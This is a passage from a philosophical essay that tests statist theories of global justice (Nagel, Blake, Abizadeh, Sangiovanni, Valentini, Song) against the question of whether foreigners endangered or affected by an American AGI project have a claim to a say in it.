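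The notes add the case of a foreigner who wants to sell goods to willing American buyers and faces special taxes. She would get the same reply as the immigrant. Nagel himself describes trade agreements as bargains between governments, each looking after its own people, and buying someone's coffee doesn't make you a member of her society. But he thinks decency should restrain the bargaining, and he calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers in ways that shut out produce from poor countries. The Bolivian farmer might already have a complaint of that kind, even without AGI.

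The reasoning about the border also applies to the project. The director gives the farmer no orders, doesn't act in her name, and doesn't need her support, so on this view he owes her no proof that he weighed Bolivian interests equally with American ones. If he puts the first data centres in Ohio because Ohio needs jobs, she can't complain that Bolivia needs them more. Many people who reject Nagel's theory would still accept that result.

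The last step of the argument is harder to transfer to AGI. When officials turn someone back at a border, they can usually say truthfully that they have left her basic rights alone. To say the same about a system that might kill the farmer, the director needs evidence about what the system will do, and the farmer has an obvious interest in whether that evidence is any good. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, notices that Nagel wavers between saying that a state owes outsiders no justification and saying that respect for their basic rights is justification enough. The difference has little practical effect at the border, but it matters a great deal for AGI, because on the second version the project does owe the farmer a justification, though a very limited one, and the director may be unable to give it.

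### The missing premise about decisions

Nagel limits his subject to socioeconomic justice on the article's first page. He says that justice between countries, in a broad sense, also includes the standards for fighting wars and the most basic human rights, but he sets these aside. The danger that one state's AGI will kill another state's people looks much more like those subjects than like socioeconomic justice.

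Nagel's article does bear on who decides. Among the things we can claim only from our fellow citizens, he lists democratic government, equal citizenship and equal opportunity, and he later adds political equality. So he denies that the farmer has a right to vote on the project on the same terms as an American. But he gives no separate argument for that denial. His reasoning is about unequal prospects in life, and he groups the political rights with the economic ones. He also doesn't discuss weaker forms of a say, such as a right to information or to an answer. These aren't political equality, and a state could give both to people who have no vote.

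To conclude from this argument that foreigners have no claim to a say, a statist must add the premise that a person has a claim to a say in a decision only if the authority making it rules her and acts in her name.

This premise is false as it stands. Suppose a surgeon meets a woman with a tumour on an island that no state governs. He could remove the tumour, but he needs her consent because it is her body, even though they share no institutions. So at least one very strong form of say, a veto, can come from a right over the thing at stake.

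A statist could answer that the patient's consent protects a prepolitical right, which humane treatment already covers. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the premise. If humane treatment sometimes includes asking people first, then foreigners can have a claim to a say without a shared state. It remains open whether exposing someone to a danger is enough like operating on her to require asking her first. The surgeon has one patient to ask and will certainly cut her, whereas the project would have billions of people to ask and might never harm any of them.

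It is much easier to defend the narrower premise that only people whom an authority rules, and in whose name it acts, have a claim to an equal vote on its decisions. This implies that the Canadian whose living depends on the American economy has no claim to an equal vote in American elections, which fits most people's view of elections. But it doesn't rule out claims by foreigners to be informed, to be consulted and to have their objections answered.

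Even the narrow premise needs support that Nagel doesn't provide, because in his theory the double role doesn't give anyone a vote. The occupied Germans had that role but no vote on the occupation. Citizens' entitlement to vote must therefore rest on more than being subject to rules that someone makes in their name. A statist has to identify what else it rests on and show that foreigners lack it.

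### Duties between humanity and equality

In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Latin for "outside the state, no justice?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) distinguish weak statism, which holds that only a shared state creates duties of equality, from strong statism, which holds that only a shared state creates any duty beyond the humanitarian minimum. They take Nagel to need the strong version and argue that it is false, citing bodies such as the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). They argue that some duties require more than the humanitarian minimum but less than equality. These include duties of inclusion, under which a body whose rules shape people's lives must take account of those people when it makes the rules, even if it owes them no equal share of anything.

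Weak statism leaves room for most of the practical options for AGI. A weak statist could think that only Americans should vote and still think that officials should consult the Kenyan data worker and answer him.

Nagel doubts a similar idea, that justice comes in degrees. On this view, he might owe a weaker form of justice to a Brazilian who grows coffee and a worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer than to a Californian who picks his lettuce or a New Yorker who irons his shirts, because his ties to the first two are weaker. He finds a sliding standard less plausible than either one standard for everyone or a sharp division between members and outsiders. He asks why trade institutions would create a presumption of equal treatment if they don't act in the name of the individuals they affect.

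That is a fair question to put to someone who wants a weaker form of equality, but it is less effective against inclusion, which was never meant to be one. A club can ask its neighbours about late parties without treating them as members, and it would be odd to tell the club that it must either give them a vote or ignore them.

But statists have a better answer, which starts from the limits of this criticism. Mráz (2010) observes in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice* that Cohen and Sabel leave substantial parts of Nagel's theory untouched. Their cases depend on organisations that already exist. A statist can agree that the ILO owes the data worker some consideration when it sets labour standards, and point out that the ILO has no part in deciding whether to build AGI. No organisation connects the farmer to the project, so unless somebody creates one, there is nothing for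 her to be included in.

### Responsibility for what a state does

Miklosi tries to explain why acting in people's name matters so much. On his reconstruction, the theory depends on responsibility, because an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Many inequalities arise without anyone doing wrong, as when millions of people buy, sell and leave money to their children, and some end up much poorer than others. If anyone is responsible for the overall result, it must be the group, and a group can count as an agent only if it has central procedures for making and enforcing decisions. A state has such procedures, but humanity as a whole doesn't. Finally, a group owes a justification only to the people who share its responsibility, who are the people in whose name it acts.

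The claim about procedures draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit. In a hypothetical example of the idea, a panel of three officials has agreed to build the more powerful system only if it is safe enough and a rival is close behind.

| | Safe enough? | Rival close? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

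Each official is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for building and a majority votes against building. To act consistently, the panel needs a procedure that sometimes overrides what most of its members think. Its decisions are then not simply the sum of theirs, so the panel can bear a responsibility that no member bears alone.

Miklosi builds this argument for Nagel and then rejects it. Someone can be responsible for a situation that is good, bad or neither. If inequality is harmless when nobody is responsible for it, then finding a responsible agent can't make it unjust. If it is bad even when nobody is responsible, then it is also bad between Americans and Bolivians, and the people who contribute to it have some reason to create an institution that could reduce it.

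A statist can reply to Miklosi's dilemma that some inequalities are wrong only because of who produces them. If a parent gives her two children presents of very different value, the less favoured child has a complaint, but nobody is wronged if the same difference arises between children in separate families. A state might similarly have to treat its own members equally even if inequality isn't bad everywhere. The statist would still have to explain why a state resembles a parent in this respect, but the dilemma doesn't rule out this position.

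The farmer doesn't need to settle that dispute. Being killed is bad for her whether or not anyone is responsible, so the danger is objectionable even without a shared authority. Miklosi makes a related point in a note about a company that harms both its own employees and strangers. We don't think that sharing responsibility for what the company did puts the employees first in line for compensation. If anything, the strangers' claim seems more urgent. Likewise, American voters choose the government that runs the project, while the farmer had no part in it. This supports a strong claim to protection or compensation, though the statist can reply that neither is a say in the decision.

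In the other argument, Miklosi accepts almost all of Nagel's theory and still reaches a global conclusion. States claim a right to control their borders, not just the power to do so. They recognise the same right in one another and expect would-be immigrants to respect it. Each state's border is therefore part of one worldwide arrangement that everyone is expected to accept. By Nagel's own reasoning, everyone then has standing to demand a justification of that arrangement, so the standard of justice applies to the state system as a whole.

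This transfers well to AGI. The United States expects the farmer and her government to leave the project alone, though it doesn't order her to help. If Bolivian agents sabotaged a data centre, the United States would say that they had violated its rights. It therefore asks Bolivians to accept the rule that each state may decide what to build on its own territory. That rule is easy to defend to a foreigner when a state is building a road or a school, but much harder when it is building a machine that could kill her.

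Statists could answer by separating permission from authority. The United States might claim only that it does no wrong by building and guarding the system, not that foreigners have a duty to stand aside. Miklosi mentions this option for borders and notes that Nagel never takes it. A government that took this position on AGI would have no grounds to complain when others interfered, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting that.

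A better argument for the statist is that a just system need not justify each of its acts to everyone. Nagel says this about domestic markets, where citizens don't have to treat one another equally in every sale so long as the legal framework as a whole is just. In the same way, the rules between states might be just and still leave this decision to Americans. That seems right, and it means that the farmer's best demand under Miklosi's argument is for a rule about dangerous projects that applies to every state, rather than a say over this project. And since Miklosi is writing about how the state system distributes advantages, deriving a say from his conclusion takes an extra premise, just as the statist's argument did.

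### Bodies that already claim authority

In *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, Walton (2009) accepts for the sake of argument that justice arises only under an authority, and asks what an authority is. He tests the possible answers on Country M, an invented country whose tyrant rules by force, starves the people and builds monuments to himself. Any acceptable theory must allow that Country M is unjust.

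If an authority is a power that citizens have authorised, the theory fails, because nobody authorised the tyrant. Defining an authority as a body that claims a right to rule doesn't help, because Country M would still be unjust if the tyrant claimed no such right. That definition also covers international bodies. The United Nations claims authority over human rights, and Walton thinks the World Health Organization and the ILO plausibly claim some too.

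He prefers to define an authority by whether people have any acceptable alternative to obeying its rules. The tyrant then qualifies, but so does the WTO. A government may legally leave, but leaving would cost it trade, credibility and access to loans, and Walton wrote in 2009 that none had ever tried. The WTO also had a way of enforcing its rules. By July 2002 it had investigated 181 trade disputes, with a successful implementation rate of 83 percent in the concluded cases. (That evidence has aged. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in late 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.)

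Nagel answers that these institutions act for governments and not for individuals, so whatever they owe individuals, they owe them through their states. Walton replies that the farmer can't refuse what her government has agreed at the WTO any more than she can refuse its domestic laws. He has a point, since a rule that reaches her through an intermediary still isn't optional.

For AGI, though, the statist can concede the whole argument about the WTO and lose very little, because an authority owes people a justification for its own rules. Even if the WTO owes the farmer fair terms of trade, it doesn't follow that the United States owes her a part in the project, which isn't carrying out a WTO rule. Walton's preferred definition doesn't cover the project either, because it concerns rules that people have to obey, and the danger the farmer can't escape isn't such a rule. His argument would matter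 much more if governments set up an international AI agency with binding powers, because that agency would owe a justification to the people under its rules.

### Security that no state can provide alone

Nagel also ties justice to the state with an argument he takes from Thomas Hobbes. A just system works only if very large numbers of people follow its rules. Even people who want to be fair can't achieve much without assurance that others will comply, and a few defectors can ruin the arrangement. Only a sovereign can give that assurance, so Nagel concludes that there is no global justice without a world government.

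The project's director could similarly say that he would gladly test for another year if his rivals did the same, but that nobody can guarantee they will. Walton points out that the premises support a different conclusion equally well. If fair rules need enforcement and global institutions can't enforce them, perhaps we should give those institutions the power to do it.

Nagel holds that everyone has a duty to help create a state where there isn't one, because without government our most basic rights aren't secure. He thinks this duty doesn't require a world state because people can meet the need more or less locally. Mráz argues that the reasons for creating states are also reasons for creating a global authority. As a general claim this is open to doubt, since the Bolivian police can protect the farmer from most murderers without help from abroad. But they can't protect her from an AI system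 that escapes in another country, so for this danger Nagel's own reason for having states is also a reason for some wider authority.

The statist can reply that a body with the job of preventing disasters needn't hold elections or redistribute wealth. A small inspectorate might be enough. But Nagel expects any international body that can impose its decisions to face demands for democracy and fair treatment, and he thinks rich countries resist such bodies partly for that reason. (He also expects unjust power to come before global justice, which matters more if the project gains power over other countries.)

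### The test applied to the engineer, the data worker and the farmer

All three claimants fail the test, because the project neither rules them nor acts in their name.

The Dutch engineer's firm has a contract with the project. For Nagel, that makes the firm and the project trading partners, each looking after its own interests, and she should take her complaints about the terms to the Dutch government. Her firm's ability to delay the machines gives her bargaining power but no standing to demand a justification.

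The data worker is in almost the same position as the worker in the Philippines who assembles Nagel's computer. He has put more of his own work into the system than nearly any American citizen has, yet the citizen passes the test and he doesn't. If his labour adds anything to his claim, it must do so through cooperation, not shared authority. Andrea Sangiovanni's theory, which ties justice to cooperation, may explain how.

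The farmer does no worse on this test than the other two, even though she has no ties to the project. Only one kind of tie matters for the test, and none of the three has it.

The result could change if American officials, as part of the project, told the Dutch firm which customers it could serve. The engineer would then be working under an American rule, and a theory that ties justice to coercion, such as Michael Blake's, might give her a claim. Nagel would still ask whether the officials claimed to act in her name, because he thinks a state can coerce immigrants at its border without owing them equality.

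### Reading "no duty of equality" as "no duty"

Nagel's political conception limits socioeconomic justice to the state, but it does not permit a state to do as it likes to foreigners. Summaries of the theory often lead readers to think it does. For example, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* opens by attributing to Nagel the thesis that there is no justice outside the state, which is accurate only if "justice" means socioeconomic justice.

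What he says about everyone else is quite demanding. Every person has basic rights against violence, slavery and coercion, and anyone in immediate danger has a claim to rescue. These duties need no shared institutions, because they come from our ability to put ourselves in another person's place. They are usually light, but they can be very heavy in a particular case. You may not kill an innocent person even to save your own life. Nagel insists that such rights give each person a protected status, and that they are not a way of producing the best total result. So the director couldn't justify killing the farmer by pointing to the number of patients whom AGI would cure. (Whether he could justify a small chance of killing her is harder.)

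States come under the same limits. Nagel says a state has a right to be left alone only if it doesn't harm others. He says people must also relieve extreme threats to outsiders when they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims, and do something, if they can, to protect foreigners from the worst violations of their rights. He notes that nobody needs an institution to refrain from killing people, but protecting them across the world is practically impossible without institutions that can check what is happening and enforce the rules. He was writing about human rights abuses, but an inspectorate for dangerous AI would fit the description.

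A Canadian has no vote in American elections and no claim to an equal share of American wealth, but the United States still may not shell Toronto. If the Bolivian farmer objects that the project might kill her, and an official replies that Americans owe Bolivians no equality, he hasn't answered her objection, because she wasn't complaining about her share of the benefits.

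## Checking for coercion or cooperation across the border

Some American rules already bind people in other countries. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and some of its rules cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology. An engineer working in the Netherlands could break one of these rules. Nagel would say that this gives her no claim to equal treatment, because nobody made the rule in her name. Michael Blake would ask whether the United States coerces her, and Andrea Sangiovanni would ask whether she helps to provide the goods that Americans depend on. Both conclude that full equality is a duty only inside a state. But coercion and cooperation can cross a border, so their tests look more promising for foreigners than Nagel's.

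### Blake's argument from coercion

*Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake 2001) starts from autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. Coercion takes an option away from her and replaces her will with someone else's, so it is wrong unless someone can justify it.

States coerce people constantly. If a tenant in Ohio stops paying her rent, a court will order her out and a deputy will carry out the order. We can't just abolish this coercion, because nobody could plan a life without enforced property and contract laws. So the state must justify its laws to each person it coerces, with reasons that person couldn't reasonably reject. Property, contract and tax law largely determine who ends up with how much. The tenant could reasonably reject a set of such laws if some other workable set would leave people in her position better off. Blake thus argues from coercion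 to something like Rawls's difference principle.

In Blake's view, nothing comparable happens to a Bolivian. American trade policy may affect her greatly, but no American court will evict her. Americans therefore have a reason to limit inequality among themselves that doesn't apply to inequality between them and Bolivians. But Blake also holds that everyone has a claim to the conditions of a minimally autonomous life, and a project that killed the farmer would clearly violate that claim.

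The coercion argument is that the question of equality doesn't arise between people who share no coercive legal order. Readers sometimes take this as a point about enforcement, that there is no global justice because nobody could impose it. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, warns against that reading. It would make the argument weak, because many people think justice requires rich countries to meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, even though most countries miss it and nobody can make them pay.

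Blake's conclusion is about shares of wealth, but coercion may be a better reason for giving people a say. *On the surprising implications of coercion theory* sets out a dilemma. If people need state coercion to be autonomous, that need may fully justify the coercion, and then the state doesn't also owe them equal shares. If the need doesn't fully justify it, equal shares won't repair the wrong, though equal political power might. The second half is persuasive. Someone whose neighbour orders her about would want the orders to stop, or at least a say in what they were, and a cheque wouldn't satisfy her.

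### Abizadeh on borders

Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, grants Blake's premise that coercion creates a duty of equality, but disputes that a state can tell outsiders, as Blake imagines, "We do not coerce you". States use force every day to keep outsiders from crossing their borders. Abizadeh argues that if coercion creates a duty of equality, the duty therefore extends to the whole world.

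Blake answers that each form of coercion needs its own justification, and that keeping someone out differs from governing her. Abizadeh considers three differences and finds none that could matter this much. The first is that domestic law might affect people's lives more deeply, but people sell everything they own and risk death to get across a border. The second is that domestic law coerces through a legal system, while states often deal with foreigners by executive decision. Abizadeh calls it perverse to limit the duty to legal coercion, because a state would then owe foreigners less precisely because it coerced them without law. (He makes the same charge against Nagel, whose theory would let a tyrant escape the demands of justice by dropping any pretence of ruling in his subjects' name.) The third is that property and contract law regulate how people produce and exchange things, but border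 controls do that too, as they do for migrant workers.

Blake's argument also has a logical gap. It shows at most that coercion is enough to create a duty of equality. To leave foreigners out, Blake has to show that nothing else is enough, because a state that doesn't coerce them could still owe them equality for another reason.

Abizadeh is right about the facts, but Blake's answer is better than Abizadeh allows. A bouncer coerces the people he turns away from a nightclub and owes them a reason, but not a share of the takings. Someone who faces a single prohibition can demand a justification for it. It is much less clear that she can demand everything a citizen can, since the citizen faces thousands of rules from birth and mostly can't leave. If that is correct, the coercion test gives foreigners claims only about the particular rules that coerce them. A migrant could demand reasons for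 the border law, and an engineer for the export rule.

### Miller on prevention

David Miller denies that the border coerces most foreigners. *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) sets out his view to reply to it. On this view, a threat coerces someone if it is meant to make her do a fairly specific thing, such as pay a tax. A threat meant to prevent her from doing one thing isn't coercion, so long as it leaves her enough worthwhile alternatives. Miller imagines the owner of a remote Scottish island who threatens that anyone who lands there will be shot. Most people have no wish to go there, and it would be strange to say he was coercing all of them.

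Export controls are a clear case of prevention. They bar the engineer's firm from selling in some places and leave it free to sell elsewhere. If Miller is right, they might not coerce anyone.

Abizadeh replies that Miller confuses being under a threat with having the threat carried out. A law against murder is purely preventive, and anyone can avoid prison by not murdering people, but the law still works by threatening people with prison. Miller himself made the same criticism of the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1989. Abizadeh adds that if only laws requiring people to do something needed a democratic justification, much of criminal and property law would need none.

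Their disagreement is clearest in an example. Jane tells Peter that she won't come with him if he goes to a certain Thai restaurant, but that she will go anywhere else. She isn't coercing him, and Miller concludes that ruling out one option among many doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. Abizadeh changes the threat so that Jane will kill Peter or lock him up if he goes there. Jane is now plainly coercing Peter because she is threatening force, even though he can still eat at every other restaurant in town.

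This defeats Miller's claim about what counts as coercion. He may still be right that the alternatives affect how serious the complaint is. A firm that loses one market out of thirty has less to complain about than a refugee whom guards keep out of the only safe country she can reach.

The dispute matters here because Abizadeh holds that a coercive law is democratically legitimate only if the people subject to it have a right to take part, as free and equal persons, in making it. This is a version of the all-subjected principle, which would give no say to the foreign fishermen in Goodin's example. Abizadeh applies it to foreigners at the border. It would give them far more than a right to be given reasons, but only over the law that coerces them. A Mexican could claim a part in making American border law, but that would not give him a say in how Ohio runs its schools.

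### Sangiovanni's state without police

In *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, Sangiovanni (2016) thinks coercion is the wrong thing to look for. He returns to an example he first published in 2007, in which a terrorist attack disables a just state's police and army for several years, along with anything that might replace them. Crime rises, but society doesn't collapse. People feel solidarity after the attack, and each knows that most others will keep obeying the law. The legislature still meets, courts settle disputes, and people pay their taxes.

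A group of rich citizens then announces that it no longer owes the high taxes that keep incomes fairly equal. Its members argue, as Blake's theory seems to allow, that equality was required only to justify coercion, which has now ended. They don't claim that other people have stopped paying. Sangiovanni thinks they are obviously wrong, because the loss of the police hasn't changed anything that made the tax fair.

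Blake first answers that such a society is very unlikely. This is a weak reply, because his own book contains 16 cases about the invented countries of Borduria and Sylvania. He also answers that a threat remains, because anyone who breaks the law risks losing its protection. Sangiovanni removes that threat too. In his version, everybody knows that nothing will happen to people who don't pay, but they pay anyway out of fairness, and the rich group's argument is still no better.

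The example shows that coercion isn't necessary for duties of equality. Sangiovanni also argues that coercion doesn't determine whose interests count. Suppose a man threatens to break your arm unless you give him your car, which he needs to rescue ten people from drowning. His threat needs a strong justification, and the ten people's interest in surviving provides one, even though nobody coerced them. So when Blake says that a state must justify its coercion of Americans by what it does for the worst-off Americans, we can ask why benefits and harms to other people shouldn't count too.

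This matters for AGI. If Congress taxes the tenant in Ohio to pay for the project, it coerces her and not the Bolivian farmer. But whether the tax is justified depends partly on whether the project might kill the farmer, so the farmer's life counts in the justification that the United States owes its own citizens. It doesn't follow that the farmer has a say, just as the drowning people don't have to take part in the argument about the car. Still, a statist can't leave her out of the calculation just because the United States doesn't coerce her.

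### A fair return for contributions

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, sets out Sangiovanni's alternative theory, which rests on reciprocity, the idea that people owe a fair return to those who have given them something. A successful lawyer or shop owner depends on courts, stable property and a working market, which exist because millions of other people obey the law, pay taxes and do their part. Everyone needs these collective goods to make and carry out a plan of life, and Sangiovanni holds that the people who jointly maintain them owe one another equality.

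The contributions needn't be large or equal. Even in a minimal state, which provides only courts, police and an army, the rich could not have become rich without the cooperation of the poor. Continuing to pay for the courts and the police would not be a fair return for that cooperation. Someone who contributes slightly less than his neighbour is not therefore owed slightly less. Sangiovanni applies the theory to disabled citizens, who obey the laws and pay taxes like everyone else but can't get into buildings.

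The theory stops at the border for an empirical reason. Sangiovanni thinks that no global body has the money, laws or officials to sustain a market and a legal system, and that existing global rules depend on states to carry them out. But unlike Nagel, he allows duties of justice to weaken gradually. Members of the European Union share some institutions and owe one another more than basic humanitarian duties but less than full equality. A foreigner who contributes a little could therefore have a modest claim.

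Heaney accepts the moral part of the theory but disputes the facts. He argues that owning capital abroad and some kinds of international trade can create the relevant kind of reciprocity. An older remark by Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts against extending this argument very far. Barry said that trade doesn't make the traders a single cooperative enterprise, and that the spice trade did not unite East and West.

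Barry seems right about the spice trade, since London could have a legal system without pepper. AI is a harder case, because an AI system could be more like pepper or more like a court. Foreigners who help to build AGI are at first only helping to make a product. But if Americans came to depend on it for their hospitals, schools and legal advice, those foreigners would have contributed to the kind of goods Sangiovanni has in mind.

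### Rules without a single author

Valentini (2011), in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, keeps the idea that justice is about coercion but widens the definition of coercion. She accuses statists of a "fetishism of state coercion", since the state is often the remedy for coercion among people who have no government. She also points out that many serious restrictions on freedom involve no threat. Farm subsidies of the kind Nagel calls indecent, for example, threaten nobody but reduce the incomes of farmers in poor countries.

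Valentini distinguishes two kinds of coercion. In interactional coercion, a person or organisation foreseeably, avoidably and non-trivially restricts someone's freedom, compared with what that person could have done without the interference. On this definition, a chief executive who dismisses half his workforce coerces them, though he may be able to justify it. Someone who eats the last biscuit on a shared plate doesn't coerce the colleague who wanted it. Systemic coercion works through a system of rules that enough people support, without any one person deciding the result. Valentini argues that interactional coercion between states calls for rules about interference, while systemic coercion calls for principles of socioeconomic justice. Since both exist internationally, she thinks statists and cosmopolitans are each right about part of the subject.

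The definition handles Nozick's suitors well. A woman who turns a man down leaves him as free as he would have been if she had never interfered with him, so she hasn't coerced him. It is less clear whether the definition counts endangering someone as coercion. If the system escapes and kills the farmer, the project has restricted her freedom completely. But if it never escapes, she may live exactly as she would have without the project, and it is hard to say which of her options the project took away.

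Valentini deliberately doesn't choose between theories of freedom, but the choice matters here. On one theory, people are free so long as nobody interferes with them, so the farmer loses no freedom unless the disaster happens. On another, living under someone else's unchecked power already makes a person unfree, as a slave is unfree even if his master is kind. The project's director can decide to put the farmer in danger without answering to her. That looks like unchecked power, though the comparison isn't exact, because a master controls what he does to his slave, while nobody controls an escaped system.

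Statists were attracted to coercion because they wanted a narrow relation between a state and its own people, and a definition wide enough to include the farmer loses much of that narrowness. If every foreseeable, avoidable and serious restriction of freedom counts as coercion, the test is nearly the same as a version of the all-affected principle that counts only harms.

### Chips, suppliers and data work

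None of these works applies its test to AI, so the applications here are extrapolations. Coercion is easiest to find in American export rules that cover goods made abroad. A Dutch firm that breaks such a rule may be fined and lose its American suppliers, and individuals who knowingly violate American export law can also face prison. Miller would still say that the engineer has plenty of other options. On Abizadeh's account, the rule coerces her if it applies to her own work, in which case she should have a say in making it.

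Pressure on an allied government is harder to classify. In September 2023, after years of American lobbying, the Netherlands began to require export licences for some machines that print circuits on chips. Suppose American officials had told the Dutch government that Dutch firms would lose American components if it refused. Sangiovanni discusses a similar case, in which one state will continue to trade with another only if it may use the other's military bases. For Blake, this is a threat, and therefore coercion, only if the first state already had a duty to trade. Otherwise it is an offer, however unwelcome. By that standard, the Americans would have coerced the Dutch only if the Dutch had a moral claim to the components.

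Sangiovanni replies that this standard makes Blake's theory fail within a state. A murderer has no moral claim to stay out of prison, so a just state wouldn't be coercing him by threatening to lock him up. The same goes for a just tax. A perfectly just state would then coerce nobody and, on Blake's theory, owe nobody equality, which is absurd. A statist who avoids this by dropping the moral standard has to judge the Dutch case by what would otherwise have happened, and the pressure was coercive if the components would have kept arriving without it.

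Either way, the engineer can vote against the Dutch government that adopted the restriction. That gives her a say in the Dutch rule, unless the pressure left her government no real choice. When an American rule binds her firm directly, she has no such vote, so her claim against the United States is stronger. Her claim is weakest when her government freely agrees to a restriction. Nine partners signed the declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, but their signatures alone don't show whether they were coerced.

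A say in an export rule is also much less than a say in building AGI. Her best argument for the larger say starts from the reasons that officials owe her. If they restrict her firm's sales to protect the project's lead, they have to defend the lead itself, and that requires some account of how safely they are using it. She would then be entitled to an answer about the project. But this argument depends on the rule's purpose. The Commerce Department presented the 2022 controls largely as a way to slow China's military modernisation, and officials could defend them on that ground without mentioning AGI.

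For the data worker, cooperation matters more than coercion, because no American official orders him to label anything. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour. The workers received between about 11 and 16 percent of what OpenAI paid for their labour. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs, including staff benefits and infrastructure. These figures make it reasonable to ask what a fair wage would have been, though they aren't enough to answer the question.

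Sangiovanni's theory supports the worker's claim to a fair return but doesn't show that the return should be equality. A statist can say that the worker sold his labour and was paid for it, whereas a citizen gets no wage for obeying the law and must get his return in some other way. This is a good answer if the wage was fair, but not if the worker accepted it only because he had no decent alternative. Valentini's idea of systemic coercion may describe his position better than Blake's account of coercion. If contractors in several poor countries compete for the same work, one that doubles its pay may lose the contract to another, so wages stay low without anyone ordering it.

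So he can most easily claim better terms: higher pay, medical care if the material harms him, and limits on what he has to read. Contributing work can sometimes support a claim to a say as well. German law lets employees of large companies elect half of the supervisory board, on the idea that people who work for a company should share in governing it. But that idea would first give the worker a voice at the contractor, which doesn't decide whether anyone builds AGI. To claim a say over the project, he would have to show that it is his real employer and that labelling is more than a small part of what it needs. He would also have to explain why working on the system entitles him to help decide how much danger everyone else should face. His fellow labellers may know things about the training data that officials ought to hear, which is a good reason to consult them but not to give them more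 votes than the farmer.

### Why the farmer comes last

The farmer contributes nothing to the project, so she has no claim under Sangiovanni's test, and she has almost none under Blake's. The only American law that clearly addresses her is the one against breaking into the project's computers, which threatens foreign hackers as well as American ones. Abizadeh thinks a law can coerce people who have no wish to do what it forbids, so this law may coerce her. If it does, his principle would give her and the rest of humanity a part in making it. This is a very odd basis for a hearing, since she would have standing because she might sabotage the machine rather than because it might kill her.

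The ranking is odd in other ways too. By Valentini's definition, a Chinese buyer who lost access to chips under the export controls could claim that the United States had restricted his freedom seriously and on purpose. His claim is easier to state than the farmer's, even if he wanted the chips for an equally dangerous system of his own. The Dutch engineer has a stronger claim than either if an American rule directly threatens her with prison, though all three would be in the same danger if the system escaped.

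Under both tests, a project could also owe foreigners less by cutting its ties with them. If it bought machines only from American firms and used AI to label its data, its officials would coerce fewer outsiders and depend on fewer of them, but the danger abroad would be just as great. The engineer and the data worker would then be in the same position as the farmer.

A statist can fairly reply that Blake and Sangiovanni, like Nagel, were explaining why citizens owe one another more than humane treatment, not what people owe to those they endanger. The owner of a firing range owes his staff a fair wage, but what he owes the walkers on the path behind it doesn't depend on how much they helped him. This reply avoids an absurd result for the two theories, but it also means that a statist can't infer from the farmer's lack of involvement that she has no claim to a say, because her claim rests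 on the danger, which neither theory was meant to cover.

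## Checking what adding foreigners would do to democratic accountability

Suppose the Bolivian farmer asks for a vote on the project because it endangers her. A statist can accept that the danger is real and still refuse, because giving votes to her and 7.9 billion other outsiders would damage a valuable form of democratic accountability. American citizens can question the officials who run the project and vote them out at the next election. If the whole world shared that power, it might stop working for anyone. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that she lacks the right tie to the United States, because it gives a democratic reason for excluding her.

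### Song's case for the state

Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, begins by rejecting the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that democracy is only a method for reaching decisions. Schumpeter accepted that a society could exclude people for their race or sex and still be democratic, the kind of result Goodin found absurd. Song thinks Schumpeter left out political equality, which she regards as part of democracy.

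Political equality requires that members have equal rights to vote, speak and assemble. They also need freedom of conscience, because people can't argue with one another as equals if the law suppresses some people's convictions. And they need a roughly equal chance to use these rights, but differences in money, knowledge and motivation can deprive them of that chance. A lack of motivation can reflect circumstances rather than personal choice, since someone with two jobs has little time for public meetings.

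Song thinks people won't achieve this without solidarity, which means giving some weight to other people's interests for those people's sake. A group that gives way now expects others to do the same later. Solidarity also supports economic equality. Voters may back unemployment insurance out of self-interest, since they could lose their own jobs, but most never expect to need food stamps, so to support those they have to care about the people who do.

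Song argues that the state is the best setting for democracy. It has a legislature, courts and police, so it can define and enforce people's rights. Its citizens share institutions and a political culture, which makes it easier for them to trust one another. Its representatives also know in advance whom they have to answer to.

The last point matters most for an AGI project. If the director hides a failed test, a member of Congress from Ohio who ignores it knows which voters may punish her. If each decision instead had its own electorate, made up of the people it affected, the electorate that chose the responsible delegate might no longer exist by the time anyone discovered the failed test.

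### Size and changing electorates

Song's evidence about size is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, perhaps because voters there think they might decide the result, or because each politician has fewer people to reach. But in the research she cites, turnout differs mainly between very small countries and all others. The United States is already in the larger group, so we can infer little from this about the effect of going from 340 million people to 8.2 billion.

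On the other side, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi cites a study in which larger countries did better on a standard index of democracy. Song answers that the index is too lenient, since it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. That is a good answer, but both sides are still guessing about how a democracy of eight billion people would work, because nobody has ever run one.

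Her other objection is that an electorate of everyone affected by a decision would be unstable. A tariff, a dam and a patent law each affect different people, so the electorate would change every time. People would spend their energy arguing about who may vote instead of what to do, and they would have little reason to make sacrifices for strangers they might never vote with again.

This is a serious problem for the all-affected principle as a general rule, but a much smaller one for the decision to build the more powerful system. The whole world would be the electorate for that decision and for the next one like it.

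### Miller on what democracy is for

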